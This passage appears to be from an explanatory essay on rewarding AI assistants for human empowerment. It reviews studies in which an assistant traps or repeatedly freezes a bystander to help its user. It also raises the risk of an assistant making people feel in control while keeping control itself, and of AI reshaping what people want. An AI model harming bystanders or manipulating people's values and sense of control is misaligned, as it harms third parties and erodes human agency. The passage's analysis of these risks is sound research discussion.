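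Yang and colleagues gave the assistant different powers in four environments. In the first, it walked around and could push or pull the boxes next to it. In the second, it could only push them. In the third, it had no body and could move any box. In the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. In all four, the user gained empowerment and the bystander lost it. The same happened when the researchers replaced empowerment with Du's simpler measure or with either of two measures of how many states the user could reach.

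In the first environment, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box to where it trapped the bystander in a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It had no reason to pull the box back, because the bystander's position did not affect its reward. In the fourth environment, the assistant could freeze the bystander, and it did so more and more as training went on.

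Yang and colleagues then moved the keys and goals in the first environment to make 110 variations. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it prevented the assistant from pushing the box across. So the harm doesn't depend on what people want. But all 110 variations had the same walls and starting positions, in a layout designed with a narrow hallway and a trapped user, so the 96% doesn't measure how common the harm would be in a home or a hospital. Yang and colleagues say that the harm requires some kind of bottleneck.

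The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for both people:

joint reward = empowerment of the user + empowerment of the bystander

In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned less than with an assistant that served only them. Whether that is a fault depends on the assistant's purpose. A hospital, for example, would presumably accept a robot that was slightly slower at helping a nurse if the alternative was one that shut patients in corridors.

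Adding the two scores worked in these grids, but it would not protect B in the room with the dimmer. The total is 1.57 bits with the door open and 3 bits with B locked out, so an assistant rewarded for the total would lock one of them out. A timetable that let A and B use the switch on alternate minutes would also total 3 bits a minute, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer it. It would prefer the timetable if its reward were the lower of the two people's averages, which is 1.5 bits with the timetable and zero with the lock.

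Cannell proposes to protect bystanders by having the AI empower humanity as a whole. He leaves open how to combine people's empowerment scores, and wonders whether the AI could treat everyone as a single coordinated agent. That would hide individual losses, because a group can gain power while some of its members lose all of theirs.

### Feeling in control and being in control

An AI assistant could also be rewarded for how much control people say they have. But people can feel in control when they are not, as in the stress experiment, so the assistant could learn to make people feel in control while keeping the control for itself.

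In the lander study, even an honest assistant, the empowering copilot, gave players less control over the side thrusters but more over where they landed. Players' comments suggested that it steadied the craft partly by limiting their use of those thrusters. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the craft's movement at 4.7 with this copilot and 3.6 with the other, though the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

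*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that even an AI that does exactly what people intend could leave them with less control. People's intentions depend partly on outside influences, which would include the AI. An AI that aims to satisfy what people want could therefore succeed by making them want things that are easy to provide. It could do this without seeking power or deceiving anyone, and people may still feel that the decisions are their own.

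Suppose someone picks equally often among four kinds of film, so that their choices have an entropy of 2 bits. After a year of recommendations, they pick one kind 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, and they are happy with every film. The entropy of their choices is now 0.24 bits. Standard empowerment would not change, because the person could still pick any of the four. The measure used by Myers and colleagues would fall, because it depends on what people actually do. But it would fall by the same amount if the person had simply found out what they like.

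Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to assess their effects on people's long-term agency separately from how well they satisfy people's wishes, and to limit harm to that agency even at an economic cost. In their simulations, an AI could change a person's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on that person. They suggest fixed limits on how far an AI may influence values. They also think AI systems must increasingly assess the effects on agency themselves, because people will not be able to foresee what very capable systems will do. People would then have to rely on the judgement of the systems whose influence is in question.

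Rewarding an AI for empowering humans would not necessarily stop it from changing what they want. One critic of Cannell's essay compared an AI that spends Monday earning money for someone with one that spends Monday making that person hungrier for power. Either could leave the person with more options from Tuesday onwards, and the critic could not see how the formula would score them differently. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would find it easier to produce the wealth itself. That may well be true, but it protects people's values only as long as changing those values is the less efficient method.

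### Counting someone else's options

All these proposals require an agent to estimate another person's control, which is harder than estimating its own. The copilot in the lander study made a rough estimate by simulating ten random sequences of actions and measuring how widely the craft's final positions varied. Strong gusts of wind would also increase that variation, even though they would give the player less control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

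An exact calculation has the opposite problem, because it counts actions that nobody could find. Cannell notes that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the formula treats that money as within our reach. A realistic measure has to account for what a particular person knows and could work out, and a joint reward needs such a measure for every bystander.

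One commenter on the essay had no idea how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. People understand empowerment from everyday examples, and an AI that learned the concept from those examples might not extend it sensibly to unfamiliar cases. The commenter would prefer researchers to settle on a formula and train the AI on many worked examples.

Cannell's general reply is that an AI seeking its own empowerment would face the same difficulties, so any AI capable enough to be dangerous will have solved them. But an AI can learn from misjudging its own options because it bears the consequences. When it misjudges a person's options, the person bears them, and the AI may get no signal that anything went wrong.
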